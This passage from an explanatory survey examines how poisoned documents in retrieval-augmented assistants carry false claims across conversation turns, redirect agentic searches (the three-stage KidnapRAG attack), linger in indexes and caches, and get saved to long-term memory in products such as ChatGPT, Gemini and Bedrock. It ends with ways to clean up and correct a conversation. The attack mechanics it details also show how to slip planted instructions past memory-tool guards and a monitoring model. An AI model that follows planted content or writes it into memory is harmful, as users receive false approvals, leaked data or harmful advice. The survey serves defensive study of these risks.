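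Other work confirms that the content of the history matters more than its length. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions after conversations of up to 20 turns. Some conversations consisted of procedural remarks or discussed related topics, and others were meant to steer the model towards the wrong answer. Most had a neutral or beneficial effect on accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, accuracy fell as the misleading conversations grew longer. Qwen2.5-7B also became less likely to say that it didn't know, while Phi-4-mini became more likely to. The misleading text came from the user, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the effect of documents.

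An assistant that first answers correctly can still be misled later in the conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models follow false claims from sources other than the user, and do so more often when the source appears more credible. The pattern also held when the model had already committed to an answer. If an assistant correctly says the limit is $500 and a later search returns a page announcing that it has risen to $5,000, the assistant may well switch to the false figure.

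The model of carry-over can include the partial protection from an honest history. Let h be the probability that the model accepts the planted page after a clean turn, with h lower than g. From turn 2 on, the formula becomes

x_t = x_(t−1)[1 − (1 − s)(1 − rg)] + (1 − x_(t−1))rh

The first term covers conversations in which the previous answer relied on the false claim, and the second covers those in which it did not. I use an invented h of 0.4, which is two-thirds of g and so roughly matches AuthChain's decline on HotpotQA. With this value and the earlier numbers, the probabilities over three turns are 0.18, 0.26 and 0.33, compared with 0.18, 0.31 and 0.41 without this protection. But if the retriever finds the planted page only at turn 1, h has no effect and the probabilities are still 0.60, 0.54 and 0.49.

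## How a false answer changes what is searched for next

So far the $5,000 figure has reached later answers mainly through the prompt. It can also affect the next search, because many assistants use the conversation history to write their search queries. A query that contains the false figure may retrieve the planted page again, which then supports the next answer as well. Other assistants run several searches for a single question and choose each one based on earlier results, so a planted page can redirect the search before the assistant answers.

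### From a follow-up question to a search query

Suppose the assistant has told the employee that purchases up to $5,000 need no second signature. She says she wants three laptops at $900 each and asks, "Can I order them today?" A language model then rewrites her question for the search.

*MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark for multi-turn RAG, includes a typical prompt for this step, which instructs the model to stay close to the user's wording and add no terms that are new to the conversation. The $5,000 figure does not count as new because the assistant has already used it. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a rewriter that fills in whatever the question refers to implicitly, whether the user or the assistant mentioned it.

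The rewriter has to replace "them" with the three laptops. It may also state what permission to order depends on. The table shows three plausible rewrites and their likely effects, inferred from how retrievers score text.

| Rewritten question | Likely effect on the search |
|---|---|
| Can I order three laptops at $900 each today? | Finds pages about laptops, and perhaps no page about limits |
| Does an order of three laptops at $900 each need a second signature? | Matches the real and the planted page about equally well |
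| Can I order three laptops for $2,700 under the $5,000 limit? | Favours the planted page |

If the query mentions only laptops, the false limit can affect the answer only through the conversation history. If the query mentions the second signature but no figure, the search may return the real page, which contradicts the earlier answer. Using the history in the search can therefore expose an error as well as reinforce it.

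The figure's influence depends on the retriever. BM25, the word-matching method described earlier, commonly gives a word that occurs in n of N chunks the weight

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

In a knowledge base of 10,000 chunks, a word like "purchase" might occur in 500 of them, which would give it a weight of about 3.0. If "5,000" occurs only in the planted page and the index treats it as one word, its weight is about 8.8, and that weight counts only toward the planted page's score. A retriever that compares vectors combines the figure with the rest of the question, so the effect is probably smaller. But if the two pages differ only in the figure, even a small effect could decide which ranks higher. If both pages are in the top K, the real page still reaches the model.

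Some systems search with more than the rewrite. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a competition entry that joins the user's last message to a rewrite by GPT-5.2, which worked better than using either alone. Joining the two would dilute a false figure in the rewrite but not remove it.

Leaving earlier answers out of the rewrite isn't always possible. *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (2022) gives the example of a user who asks whether the writer Norman Finkelstein had any other critics. A correct rewrite has to name the critics already mentioned, so a wrong name in an earlier answer would end up in the query. *CHIQ* (2024), which tested ways of enriching the history before a search, found that model-generated false facts could add irrelevant terms to the query and worsen the ranking. Those errors were accidental, and no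 attacker had planted a page to match them.

The model of carry-over from the previous section can show when this route matters most. Suppose the retriever finds the planted page at turn 1, and the model accepts its claim with probability g = 0.6. Suppose also that later searches always find the page again if the previous answer relied on it, and never otherwise. The chance that the false claim lasts from one turn to the next then rises from s to

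s + (1 − s)g

With s = 0.9, the probability of a false answer at turn 3 rises only from 0.49 to 0.55. With s = 0.5, it rises from 0.15 to 0.38. Finding the page again therefore matters most when the earlier answer alone would often lose its influence.

### What experiments have measured

No one appears to have directly measured how a false answer changes the next search. Doing so would require a planted page, a false answer based on that page, and a record of what the next query contained and retrieved. Two studies from November 2026 come close, but their results differ.

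Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, recorded wrong answers that models gave without searching. They then put each model's wrong answer into a conversation as a hedged guess and let the model search a collection of about 100,000 documents. Over 100 questions, adding the guess raised the share of final answers that repeated the wrong answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron.

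The guess had no detectable effect on which pages the models retrieved. Pagadala and colleagues compared the first 50 pages from different runs using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. A run with the guess differed from a run without it about as much as two runs without it differed from each other. The guess therefore seems to have affected the answers mainly through something other than the search.

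However, nobody had planted a page that supported the wrong answer, so searching for that answer could not retrieve one. With a correct guess, Qwen3.5 retrieved an average of 58% of the pages containing the answer, up from 50%, and Nemotron retrieved 35%, up from 25%. The models may have searched for the guessed answer and found pages about it. But Nemotron's share also rose to 31% with a wrong guess, so this explanation is tentative.

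Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used collections of 19 to 29 short documents about invented people and events. Each collection supported a right and a wrong answer equally. In one condition, the user added that they believed the wrong answer but weren't sure, and asked the model to check. The table shows how this changed the results for five of the models, in percentage points.

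| Model | Search returned evidence for the right answer | Model opened such evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −55.5 | −55.0 | −43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −41.0 | −42.5 | −42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −9.5 | −32.5 | −34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | −21.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 |

The changes for Opus 5 were too small to distinguish from chance. For the two GPT models, most of the damage seems to have happened in the search. Luna repeated the wrong name in its queries more often, and the search tool ranked documents by keywords, so those queries favoured pages with that name. Xiao and Yu could not tell whether the queries were attempts to confirm the name or just copied the user's words. The distinction hardly matters for the purchase limit, since either would put $5,000 into the query.

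In this experiment, the user supplied the claim and asked the model to check it. When the model stated its own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. An assistant's earlier answer is also the model's own statement, but the planted page gives it apparent support that a hypothesis lacks. The experiment is good evidence that a false claim in the conversation can narrow a search, at least with a keyword tool and some models, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in poisoned assistants.

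The order of results can matter even when a search finds support for both the right and the wrong answer. In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, the first page of results always contained one document for each. When the document for the wrong answer came first, nine of the ten models adopted that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full, without searching, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next. A query that moves the planted page above the real one may therefore do more harm when the model chooses which results to open than when the system puts every retrieved passage into the prompt.

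### The multi-turn test in RAG Security Bench

The RAG Security Bench test described earlier is the most obvious place to look for this effect because it combines poisoned documents, a conversation and query rewriting. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model each target question and its correct answer, and had it write a conversation leading up to the question. The earlier turns had to contain much of the information in the target question, so that the last message could be short and depend on them. During the test, the assistant answered only the user's last message. The planted texts were of the same kind as in the single-turn test.

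The attacks generally became weaker, and fewer planted texts reached the prompt. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the rewriting of the search query, which moved it away from the question the attacker had written the texts for.

Rewording alone doesn't always have that effect. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that plants two documents per question, written for the original wording. It tested five rewritten versions of each question, and the retriever still reliably found the planted documents. Those versions kept the question's meaning, while a rewrite based on a whole conversation can add details or change the emphasis. That could explain why the two results differ, although the attacks also differed.

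The language model had the correct answer when it wrote the conversation, so the earlier turns may also have protected the assistant by including evidence for that answer, as in the AuthChain test in the previous section. The drop in retrieved texts supports the explanation based on rewriting, but doesn't show how much of the lower attack success rate (ASR) is due to rewriting.

Some of the recorded successes may also have causes other than the planted text. Attacks that use a chosen phrase to try to make the assistant refuse were sometimes counted as successful even when the retriever had returned no planted text. An assistant may refuse because the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, and the score would count that refusal as a success.

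The test did not include an early false answer. The scripted turns were written with knowledge of the correct answer, and the assistant did not answer any of them from the poisoned knowledge base, so an attack that succeeded at the last turn can't have carried over from an earlier poisoned answer. The test shows that a clean conversation can make a planted text harder to retrieve. After a false answer, the same rewriting step could make the text easier to retrieve, because the history would contain the attacker's figure.

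A proper test of this can't just replay a recorded conversation with different answers, because follow-up questions depend on earlier answers. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021) examined 100 recorded conversations in which a model's answers replaced the original human ones. This made 23% of the questions invalid, for example because they referred to something missing from the model's answers. In the employee's case, the false answer makes it seem unnecessary to ask who needs to sign. If the assistant had given her the real $500 limit, she would probably have asked, and that search might have returned the real approval rules.

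A simpler first test would keep the follow-up question fixed and change only whether the previous answer gives the false limit, the real one or neither. Researchers could then compare the rewritten queries and the planted page's rank in each case.

### Several searches for one question

In agentic RAG, the model itself decides, over several steps, what to search for next. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes step j of this process as

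(r_j, s_j) = π(Q, h_(j−1))

Here Q is the user's question, h_(j−1) is the record of earlier reasoning, queries and retrieved passages, and π is the model, which produces new reasoning r_j and a new query s_j. (The symbols differ slightly from the paper's to match those used earlier.) *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, defines agentic RAG partly by the dependence of each new query on this accumulated record.

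Many conversational query rewriters take only the earlier questions and answers as input, but an agent also has the retrieved passages in its context when it writes its next query. A planted page can therefore suggest a search to the agent directly, without first causing a false answer.

An agent can also settle on a false answer without an attacker. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) traces a task in which an agent had to identify a snooker match from details about the players' scores. The agent settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking all the details, and this choice shaped the rest of its search and how it interpreted what it found. It later used information about the winner to satisfy a condition about the loser, and it never abandoned the wrong match.

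Repeated searching still often protects an agent, because it can look for another source when it finds a suspicious page. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user asked whether two plants were both orchids. A poisoned page denied the true answer and supplied the attacker's instead. The agent noticed the conflict, returned to the original question and searched for the second plant.

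### How KidnapRAG redirects an agent

The KidnapRAG attack tries to prevent this kind of recovery by controlling what the agent searches for. It spreads the work over three types of planted document:

- A Bait document matches one of the agent's own searches and gives it a reason to search for something else.
- Chain-Link documents match the new search and lead the agent on to further searches, so that it moves away from the user's question.
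- A final document, called Mal-Ins, presents the attacker's answer as the conclusion of this line of research.

The new search is about a subject that appears only in the attacker's documents, so genuine documents can't displace them from the results, as they could in a search about the original question. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker can publish documents the agent might retrieve and can see its searches, which some commercial systems display. The attacker has no access to the model or the retriever.

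The table compares KidnapRAG with PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA. ReAct agents alternate between reasoning, searching and reading the results, and WebThinker is designed for models trained to reason at length. Accuracy is the share of responses that contain the correct answer.

| Agent and model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PoisonedRAG | ASR, PoisonedRAG | Accuracy, KidnapRAG | ASR, KidnapRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
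| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 56% | 8% | 20% | 64% |
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 44% | 8% | 20% | 39% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 71% | 64% | 4% | 35% | 51% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 68% | 57% | 9% | 46% | 23% |

PoisonedRAG rarely produced the attacker's answer, but it still lowered accuracy by 7 to 24 percentage points.

Choi and colleagues removed one type of document at a time to see what each contributed. They also tried merging all three into a single document. The table shows the ASR on HotpotQA for two of the models.

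| Planted documents | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| All three types | 39% | 51% |
| No Bait | 21% | 9% |
| No Chain-Link | 28% | 19% |
| No Mal-Ins | 0% | 0% |
| All merged into one | 12% | 6% |

The merged version is the most informative comparison because it kept the content of all three types but removed the sequence of searches. Its low success rate suggests that much of the attack's strength comes from leading the agent through several steps. Without the final document, the agent never gave the attacker's answer, but Qwen2.5's accuracy was still only 24%, so diverting the search was enough to make it answer most questions incorrectly.

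Adding more Chain-Link documents did not always help the attacker. For QwQ, the attack success rate rose from 19% with no Chain-Link documents to 51% with three, then fell to 31% with four. Llama gave the attacker's answer 51% of the time even with none. The main results on HotpotQA use the most successful chain length for each model, so an attacker who had to choose a length in advance might do worse.

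The attack still worked when the attacker couldn't see the agent's searches, though the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 51% to 38% with QwQ. With DeepSeek, it stayed at 23%. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### When more searching helps

The comparison with PoisonedRAG probably makes agents look better at rejecting false claims than they are. In the main experiments, the attacker wanted the same harmful response to every question, so a page had to make a very odd claim to present it as the answer to a question about orchids, whereas a purchase limit of $5,000 is a plausible answer to the employee's question.

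*ADMIT* (2025), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, gives a less reassuring result for plausible claims. Its ReAct agent wrote its own queries and could keep collecting evidence before deciding whether a claim was true. With five planted passages per claim, the attack succeeded in 88% to 94% of cases on four datasets. On three datasets, the attack succeeded more often against this agent than against a GPT-4o fact-checker that searched only once. The agent's searches retrieved nearly all the planted passages, even though the attacker didn't control the wording of the queries.

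Searching again helps only if the new search returns something better. An agent that checks the purchase limit by searching for "purchase limit" will probably find the planted page again. If the handbook has only one genuine page on the subject, more searches won't find a second independent source. The agent would have to notice that the planted and genuine pages disagree and find another reason to prefer the genuine one.

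An agent can also find a good source and fail to read it. When Pagadala and colleagues put a page with the correct answer at the top of the agent's first search results, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of their runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt raised accuracy by 57 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, compared with unaided searching. Even then, Nemotron used up its 20 rounds of searching in 19 of 51 runs and gave no answer. These samples were small, with 25 or 26 questions per model. An assistant that puts all its retrieved passages into the prompt avoids the problem of unopened pages, but an agent that reads only titles and previews may miss a correction on a page it found.

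Earlier searches can also make an agent less likely to change direction. Xiao and Yu had models continue from either a record of ten searches that had followed a dead end or an equally long record of neutral searches. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87% of runs after the neutral record, but in only 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models also switched less often after the dead end, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax showed no difference. This may be part of why Chain-Link documents work, although the dead ends in these tests contained no instructions to continue.

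Describing the earlier work as the models' own or as another assistant's made no detectable difference to how often the models changed direction. The content of the record seems to have mattered more than its supposed author.

### From the agent's next search to the user's next question

These results apply only partly to a conversation, because nobody intervenes between an agent's searches, whereas the employee writes a new message before each answer. If a planted page had drawn the assistant towards an unrelated subject, her question about laptops would probably bring it back, and she might notice that the previous answer made no sense. A false purchase limit can affect the next search without changing the subject, because it fits naturally into her next question.

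The two settings also differ in what can influence the next query. KidnapRAG relies on the agent reading one planted document and then choosing the search that leads to the next. If a conversational system keeps only questions and answers, a search suggested by a planted document can influence the next query only if the assistant repeats the suggestion in an answer. A rewriter whose task is to clarify the user's question also has less freedom than an agent to search for something new.

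KidnapRAG's Bait documents match searches that the attacker has seen or guessed for a particular question. The employee's follow-up is probably harder to guess than her opening question, so the attacker is also less likely to have a document that matches it.

The agent results are more relevant when an agentic assistant keeps its search results in the conversation. When the employee asks a second question, the conversation would then already contain the planted pages, the assistant's queries and the conclusions it drew. The dead-end experiment suggests that this record could make some models slower to change direction, but those models were still working on the same question. None of these studies measured whether the diversion continues after the user asks a new question.

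## What remains after the conversation ends

The employee's next conversation starts with an empty history, but the $5,000 limit may persist. The planted page is still in the knowledge base, where it can mislead the next person who asks. Even if someone deletes the page, copies of its text may survive in the search index or a cache. An assistant with stored memory may also have saved the limit as a note, which it will read in her later conversations.

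### The page and the next user

Starting a new conversation is a common remedy for a confused assistant, but it does little against a planted page. The new question triggers a new search, and the page matches it as well as before. If n employees ask about the limit, the retriever finds the page with probability r, and the model accepts its claim with probability g, then the expected number of misled employees is

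n × r × g

With 200 questions, r = 1 and the invented value g = 0.6 used earlier, one page misleads 120 people with no further work by the attacker.

The real number would probably be less predictable. An attack success rate is an average over many different questions, but these employees all ask about the same page, so the assistant receives nearly the same prompt each time. The page will therefore probably mislead either most of them or very few.

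The conversations can also leave new documents behind. If the company indexes what staff write with the assistant, a later search could return the laptop order note, and deleting the planted page would not remove the note.

### Copies that outlive the source

A retriever searches chunks and vectors that the system made earlier from the files, so deleting a file changes the answers only after the system updates those copies. Eric (2026) tested this with an invented refund policy, as described in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data Poisoning and Knowledge-Base Contamination"), a post on a Taiwanese developer site. The approved version allowed refunds for 30 days, and an unreviewed edit changed this to 180 days. Eric ran five queries in each of four states.

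| State | Valid version in the source records | Version in the searchable copy | Queries that retrieved the 180-day version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 30 days | 30 days | 0 of 5 |
| After the edit | 180 days | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
| Edit withdrawn | 30 days | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
| Searchable copy rebuilt | 30 days | 30 days | 0 of 5 |

In the third state, an administrator who checked the source records would have thought the problem was solved, but the model was still receiving the false policy.

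The five queries are not independent evidence, because the retriever was deterministic and returned one passage, so only the model's wording could vary between runs. The test demonstrates the mechanism but can't measure how often real systems fall out of date. Eric lists several ordinary causes, including failed rebuild jobs, blocked queues, long-lived caches and incomplete deletions.

Caches can cause the same problem on the web. *HackedGPT*, a November 2025 report by the security firm Tenable, found signs of a cache in ChatGPT, which answered questions about a page it had already opened without visiting the page again. If the owner had corrected the page in the meantime, ChatGPT could have missed the correction. A system that caches finished answers could even return the $5,000 limit without running a search.

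### From a page to a saved note

Stored memory can carry the false limit into a conversation in which the assistant never consults the handbook. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the change to a memory M as

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

where U is the user's input, including any document, and W is the component that decides what to save. In a later conversation with input U′, the response is

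y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

where R selects notes from memory and G is the model that writes the response. The document is part of U but not of U′, so only the note can link the two conversations. In the handbook case, the steps might be:

1. The assistant reads the planted page to answer the question about the limit.
2. It saves a note that this user can make purchases up to $5,000 without a second signature.
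3. Weeks later, she asks for help equipping a new colleague, and the software adds the note to the prompt.
4. The assistant plans a $3,000 order and leaves out the second signature.

Systems differ most at the second and third steps. In ChatGPT, the model itself calls a memory tool, and the software puts every saved memory into the prompt. Mem0, an open-source memory system, uses a separate manager to choose what to save. When a new question arrives, it searches for the memories closest to that question.

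### How often assistants save and use a false note

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models on 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory about the user. The document contained text designed to make the assistant save the memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was about the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should behave in conversation. In the other 200, it was about actions, such as where to upload files. The researchers then mixed 400 of the false memories with ordinary ones and started new conversations without the documents.

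The table gives the results when the model controlled its own memory tool. The "used" columns cover new questions related to the memory and count only cases where the software had recalled that memory.

| Model | Behaviour memory saved | Behaviour memory used | Action memory saved | Action memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
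| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude's advantage was almost entirely at the saving step. It rarely saved a false memory about actions, but when one was in its prompt, Claude acted on it 60% of the time.

The software recalled the false memory for at least 90% of related questions but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Even when it recalled the memory for an unrelated question, the memory affected at most 17% of the conversations. A false purchase limit would therefore mostly do harm when the employee was buying something, even if she didn't mention the handbook or the limit.

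These rates depend on carefully optimised text. A simpler attack put the false memory in a fake user review. It got GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to save a behaviour memory less than 5% of the time and never worked on Claude, but it succeeded 62% to 79% of the time on the other three models. No test used a page that merely gave a wrong figure, so it is unclear how often an assistant would save the $5,000 limit unprompted. It could happen, since Tenable reports that ChatGPT also saves information it considers important without being asked.

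Pulipaka and colleagues also repeated some of their successful attacks by hand on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. These results are evidence that the problem exists in real products, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

### One poisoned result over many sessions

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed a single poisoned tool result through a series of later tasks. Each task began with a fresh context, so the poison could reach it only through memory. The table shows results for five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, over 93 series of 3 to 35 tasks in areas such as banking and office work. For the last column, another model tuned the poisoned text to each memory system.

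| Memory system | Series in which the system saved the poison | Later tasks that recalled it | Later tasks that followed it | Later tasks that followed the tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Four of the systems saved the poisoned text nearly every time, so most of the difference between them arose after it was saved. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned only short facts that didn't include it.

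When an agent followed a poisoned note, the memory system could also save a record of that task as a new poisoned note. With A-MEM and the tuned text, agents recalled at least one of these later notes in 63% of the tasks where they recalled any poisoned note, so deleting the original would not have protected those tasks.

Other memories can reduce the effect of a poisoned one. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, then ran longer, mixed series of tasks. Letta never followed the poisoned memory. Memora followed it in only 5% of later tasks, but 45% of its series contained at least one such task.

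*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes an attack in which a personal assistant receives one email meant to make it save the content without telling the user. The study mainly concerns instructions and preferences, but it also covers false facts. Over 56 test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on the OpenClaw assistant with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and Sonnet 4.6.

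### Cases in commercial assistants

In several documented cases, the vendor had already tried to keep outside text away from the memory tool, but the attack got around this by passing instructions through the conversation. Google's Gemini generally did not call sensitive tools while processing an untrusted document. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a 2025 security blog post, describes a document that made Gemini include a conditional instruction in its summary. When the user replied normally at the next turn, Gemini treated the reply as permission and saved several false facts, including that the user was 102 years old. Google rated both the likelihood and impact of the risk as low.

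ChatGPT assigned web browsing to a second model that had no access to the user's memories. Tenable found that this model's output could still contain instructions for ChatGPT, which read them as part of the conversation and updated its memory.

A session summary can also carry an attack into later conversations. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) describes a test by Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks, on a travel assistant built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. A web page influenced the summary that the software wrote at the end of the session, and the software then included this summary in the system instructions for later sessions. The assistant's visible answers showed no sign of the attack. Developers can set Bedrock to keep such summaries for up to 365 days. Amazon replied that its optional guardrails, which the team had left off, protect effectively against this attack.

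Most demonstrations of this kind aimed to steal data, and vendors have sometimes blocked the theft but left the memory open to poisoning. In September 2024, OpenAI closed the channel that a poisoned memory in the ChatGPT Mac app could use to send out the user's messages, but a website or document could still plant memories, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack in which a shared file wrote lasting rules into ChatGPT's memory. Radware's researchers also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Radware reported the attack in September 2025, and OpenAI released a fix that December.

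Companies have also tried memory poisoning as marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies using about 50 different prompts that asked assistants to remember a company as a trusted source, or something similar. The companies hid these prompts in links, typically behind buttons offering an AI summary, so the prompts reached the assistant as if the user had typed them. Microsoft does not report how many of these attempts succeeded.

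### Why a saved note is hard to question

An employee who doubts a retrieved page can open it, check who wrote it and compare it with other pages. The employee may be unable to do any of this with a saved note, because the process that writes notes often drops the source, as in the factwashing cases described earlier. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents also retrieve stored entries without verifying where they came from.

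The note may also make a document's claim look like the user's own. "The handbook sets the limit at $5,000" names a source that someone can check, but "The user can approve purchases up to $5,000" reads like something the employee told the assistant about herself. Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories were most effective when they resembled useful background, such as a preference or a workflow requirement, because the model could follow them while appearing to do what the user had asked.

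The note can gain further authority from where the software places it. ChatGPT appends memories to the system prompt, and Bedrock adds its summaries to the system instructions, so text from an outside page can end up above the user's messages in the instruction hierarchy. Wang found that preferences injected through a system prompt lasted for the whole conversation, a finding more relevant to these notes than to retrieved pages.

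*ZoneClaw* (2026) gives an example that resembles the handbook page. A user asked an agent to read new email and update its memory file. One message, presented as a notice from the IT department, claimed that the company now copied outgoing mail to a certain address. The agent saved this claim alongside three genuine facts, and in a later session it added the address to an email as if this were standard procedure. A monitoring model had approved the note as ordinary guidance before the agent saved it. Nothing in the note looked malicious, and the monitor had no way to check the company's real procedure.

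### What users can see

Several assistants let users inspect their saved memories. ChatGPT shows a "Memory updated" notice and lists saved memories in its settings. Gemini shows an indicator that links to a page of saved information, and Microsoft 365 Copilot has a page where users can view and delete individual memories.

These lists may not cover everything the assistant can recall. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, and AI Toolbox, citing OpenAI's help pages in September 2026, reports that the memory summary shown to users may omit details that ChatGPT can use. Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, found that Claude receives a daily summary of recent conversations in every chat and can also search the user's full history. A false purchase limit missing from the summary could still turn up in such a search.

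Even a complete list helps only if the user recognises the error. The employee would notice an entry giving her age as 102, but she has no reason to doubt one about a $5,000 limit, because the assistant told her the same thing.

### What a full clean-up must cover

The order matters, because a copy left in one place can restore the false claim in another:

1. The source. The operator removes the planted page and any documents that repeat its claim, and closes the access that let the attacker add it. Otherwise the next rebuild puts the claim back into the index.
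2. The index. The system deletes or rebuilds the chunks and vectors made from those documents, including those in replicas and backups. Eric recommends repeating a fixed query afterwards to confirm that the old version no longer appears.
3. Caches. These include stored copies of pages, search results and finished answers.
4. Open conversations. Their histories may still contain the page or the false answer, and a system that writes summaries could save the claim again after someone has cleaned the memory. Records of which passages each conversation received would help the operator find them.
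5. Stored memory. This includes the original note, later copies, summaries and past chats that the assistant can search. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not delete memories saved from it, so users have to remove both. If a user turns off ChatGPT's use of past chats, OpenAI schedules the information derived from them for deletion within 30 days, but the chats themselves remain.

Asking the assistant about the purchase limit in a new conversation is a useful but insufficient test of stored memory. In the Graphiti run, the memory system kept a poisoned text that one search failed to return, and a differently worded question might still find it.

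## Correcting a conversation that already contains the false claim

Suppose the assistant has already told the employee that the limit is $5,000, given her the go-ahead for her laptops and drafted an order note when a colleague tells her the limit looks wrong. The operator can delete the planted page and its copies, but her open conversation still contains the answers that relied on it. She could tell the assistant to disregard those answers or ask it to check its work, or the software could remove part of the history. In experiments with false claims in conversations, removal worked much better than instructions, but it requires knowing what to remove.

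### Telling the model to disregard the claim

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was tested on 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from the harder MMLU-Pro, for a total of 14 pairs of model and dataset. In each conversation, a user argued for a fixed wrong answer over three turns, first tentatively and finally with certainty. Shnaidman then tried various repairs and asked the question again.

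A model may find a wrong answer plausible even without any pressure, so the study compares each result with the same model's result in a clean conversation. If w is the answer the user argued for, the hysteresis gap is

gap = p(w after the repair) − p(w in a clean conversation)

After a plain request to reset the conversation and ignore the earlier messages, the models gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.404, compared with 0.101 in a clean conversation. This gap of 0.303 indicates hysteresis, which means that a system's present state depends on its past. A gap of zero would mean that the false claim had no remaining effect. The models ranked the wrong answer first for 41.2% of questions.

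Shnaidman counted a pair as restored only if the average gap was within 0.025 of zero, accuracy was at most one percentage point below the clean level, and three other measures were close to their clean values.

| Repair | What remains of the false history | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Request to reset and ignore earlier messages | All of it | 2 |
| User says the earlier claim was wrong | All of it | 2 |
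| System message says to ignore unsupported claims | All of it | 2 |
| Model told to verify the answer first | All of it | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the history | A summary that omits the claim | 11 |
| Software reconstructs the task | A note that it excluded earlier claims | 12 |
| Software removes the false history | Nothing | 14 |

Current models might do better at self-verification than this result suggests if they reason at length before answering. Shnaidman read the probabilities of the answer letters directly after the prompt, so the models tested could not write out a check first.

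The last row covers two versions of removal. One left a prompt identical to the clean baseline, so it had to restore all 14 pairs. The other removed everything before the request to reset but kept the request itself. It also restored all 14 pairs, which is more informative because the setup didn't guarantee that result.

The neutral summary was a fixed text that mentioned that the conversation had covered some answer options but did not name any. A summary that a model writes from the conversation could easily repeat the false claim. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, compared summaries with full histories in conversations where a user made an ambiguous request and later clarified it. They used two Gemini 2.5 models and scored how much of the mistaken interpretation remained in the final output. The score was 0.177 with the full history and 0.228 with a summary,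 although the summary raised the share of successful tasks from 43.2% to 48.7%.

Removing only part of the false history was not enough. Shnaidman took five pairs with large gaps and removed the user's three claims one at a time, starting with the most insistent. The average gap fell from 0.462 to 0.408, then to 0.278, and finally to 0.001. In the handbook conversation, someone might delete the answer that states the $5,000 limit but overlook the later one that says the laptop order needs no second signature.

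### From an insistent user to a planted page

In these tests the false claim came from a user who kept repeating it, and the study did not test retrieval. The history also contained the model's own replies, and Shnaidman could not separate their influence from the user's. Exploratory tests with free-text answers gave weaker and more variable results.

In one control experiment, the earlier conversation noted only that some people mention the wrong answer. The gap was 0.165, about half as large as under user pressure, so the source seems to matter. A planted page states its claim as fact and the assistant then repeats it, so its effect could be smaller or larger than that of user pressure or a mere mention. The gap was still 0.072 when the conversation called the answer unsupported or incorrect, so an operator who left the $5,000 figure in the history and labelled it as false might not remove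 all its influence.

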